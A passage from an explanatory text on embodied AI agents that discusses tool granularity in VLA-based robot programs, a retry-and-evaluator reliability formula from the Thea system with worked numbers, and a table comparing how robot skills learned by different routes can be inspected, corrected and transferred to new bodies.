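How much the program makes explicit depends on the size of its tools. If one tool wraps an entire VLA policy, the line "place the mug on the shelf" adds nothing to the original instruction. The tool may also inherit the policy's tendency to do whatever the scene usually calls for. In *Embodied Skill Bench*, GPT-5.6 Sol's own selection of skills succeeded on 92% of tasks with altered wording, but on only 40% with altered goals and 36% with swapped layouts, the pattern one would expect from such a tendency. Smaller tools, such as "move 2 centimetres left", put more of the technique in the program, but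 the language model chooses the distance, and its weights are no easier to read than the policy's.

Even when the tools stay the same, a written procedure can make them more reliable. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents*, built a system called Thea in which a language model calls robot policies as tools and a separate evaluator judges each result. If a tool succeeds with probability p and the evaluator is right with probability α, the chance of trying again after an attempt is

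r = p(1 − α) + (1 − p)α

The first term covers successes that the evaluator mistakes for failures, and the second covers failures that it catches. With up to k attempts, a step ends in a true success that the evaluator accepts with probability

p\* = pα(1 − rᵏ) / (1 − r)

If a task has ten steps and the robot succeeds at each with probability p = 0.85, it completes the task 20% of the time without retries (0.85¹⁰). With five attempts per step and an evaluator that is right 90% of the time, the probability of success per step (p\*) rises to 0.98, and the robot completes the task 82% of the time. With an evaluator that is right only half of the time, it completes the task 14% of the time, which is worse than having no evaluator.

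The tool grasps no better than before, and the gain comes entirely from checking and repeating. Wang and colleagues regard their formula as a lower bound for a well-designed system, because such a system would diagnose each failure and adjust the next attempt. That is too optimistic for some tasks. An arm that fails because the mug is wet may fail five times for the same reason, and if the mug shatters, the arm cannot try again.

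### Inspecting, correcting and moving a skill

The routes differ in what their users can see and change afterwards:

| Route | Open to inspection | Way to correct a fault | Needed for a new body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | The recordings | Change the recordings and retrain | New recordings, or prior training on varied bodies |
| Video prompt | The video | Record another video | A model that already controls the new body |
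| Distillation | The teacher's answers in any chosen situation | Correct the teacher and retrain | Matching actions, or a way to convert them |
| Practice with a reward | The reward and the results of practice | Change the reward and practise again | More practice |
| Procedure with tools | The steps and a log of tool calls | Edit a step or replace a tool | New tools behind the same steps |

A fault may not be visible even in something that people can inspect. Suppose the arm sets mugs down too hard. An engineer can add "lower the mug slowly" to a written procedure, but this helps only if the tool accepts a speed. If the tool is a VLA policy that learned from hurried demonstrators, the fault is in its weights, and the engineer has to retrain or replace it. With a video prompt, the owner can record a gentler example within minutes, though a video may not show the difference between a light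 touch and a firm one. A reward that uses force-sensor readings addresses the fault most directly, but the robot needs more practice and may break some mugs.

A written procedure is the easiest part to transfer to another robot, because "find the mug" means the same on any robot. Wang and colleagues ran Thea on three different robot platforms by giving the language model a description of each body and its cameras. However, the reliability of each step can differ between robots. A company that transfers the mug procedure to an arm with a softer gripper can keep all five lines, but it has to measure again how often the grasps hold. It also has to check step 4, because soft fingers may touch each other around a thin handle and make the gripper look empty when it is holding the mug.
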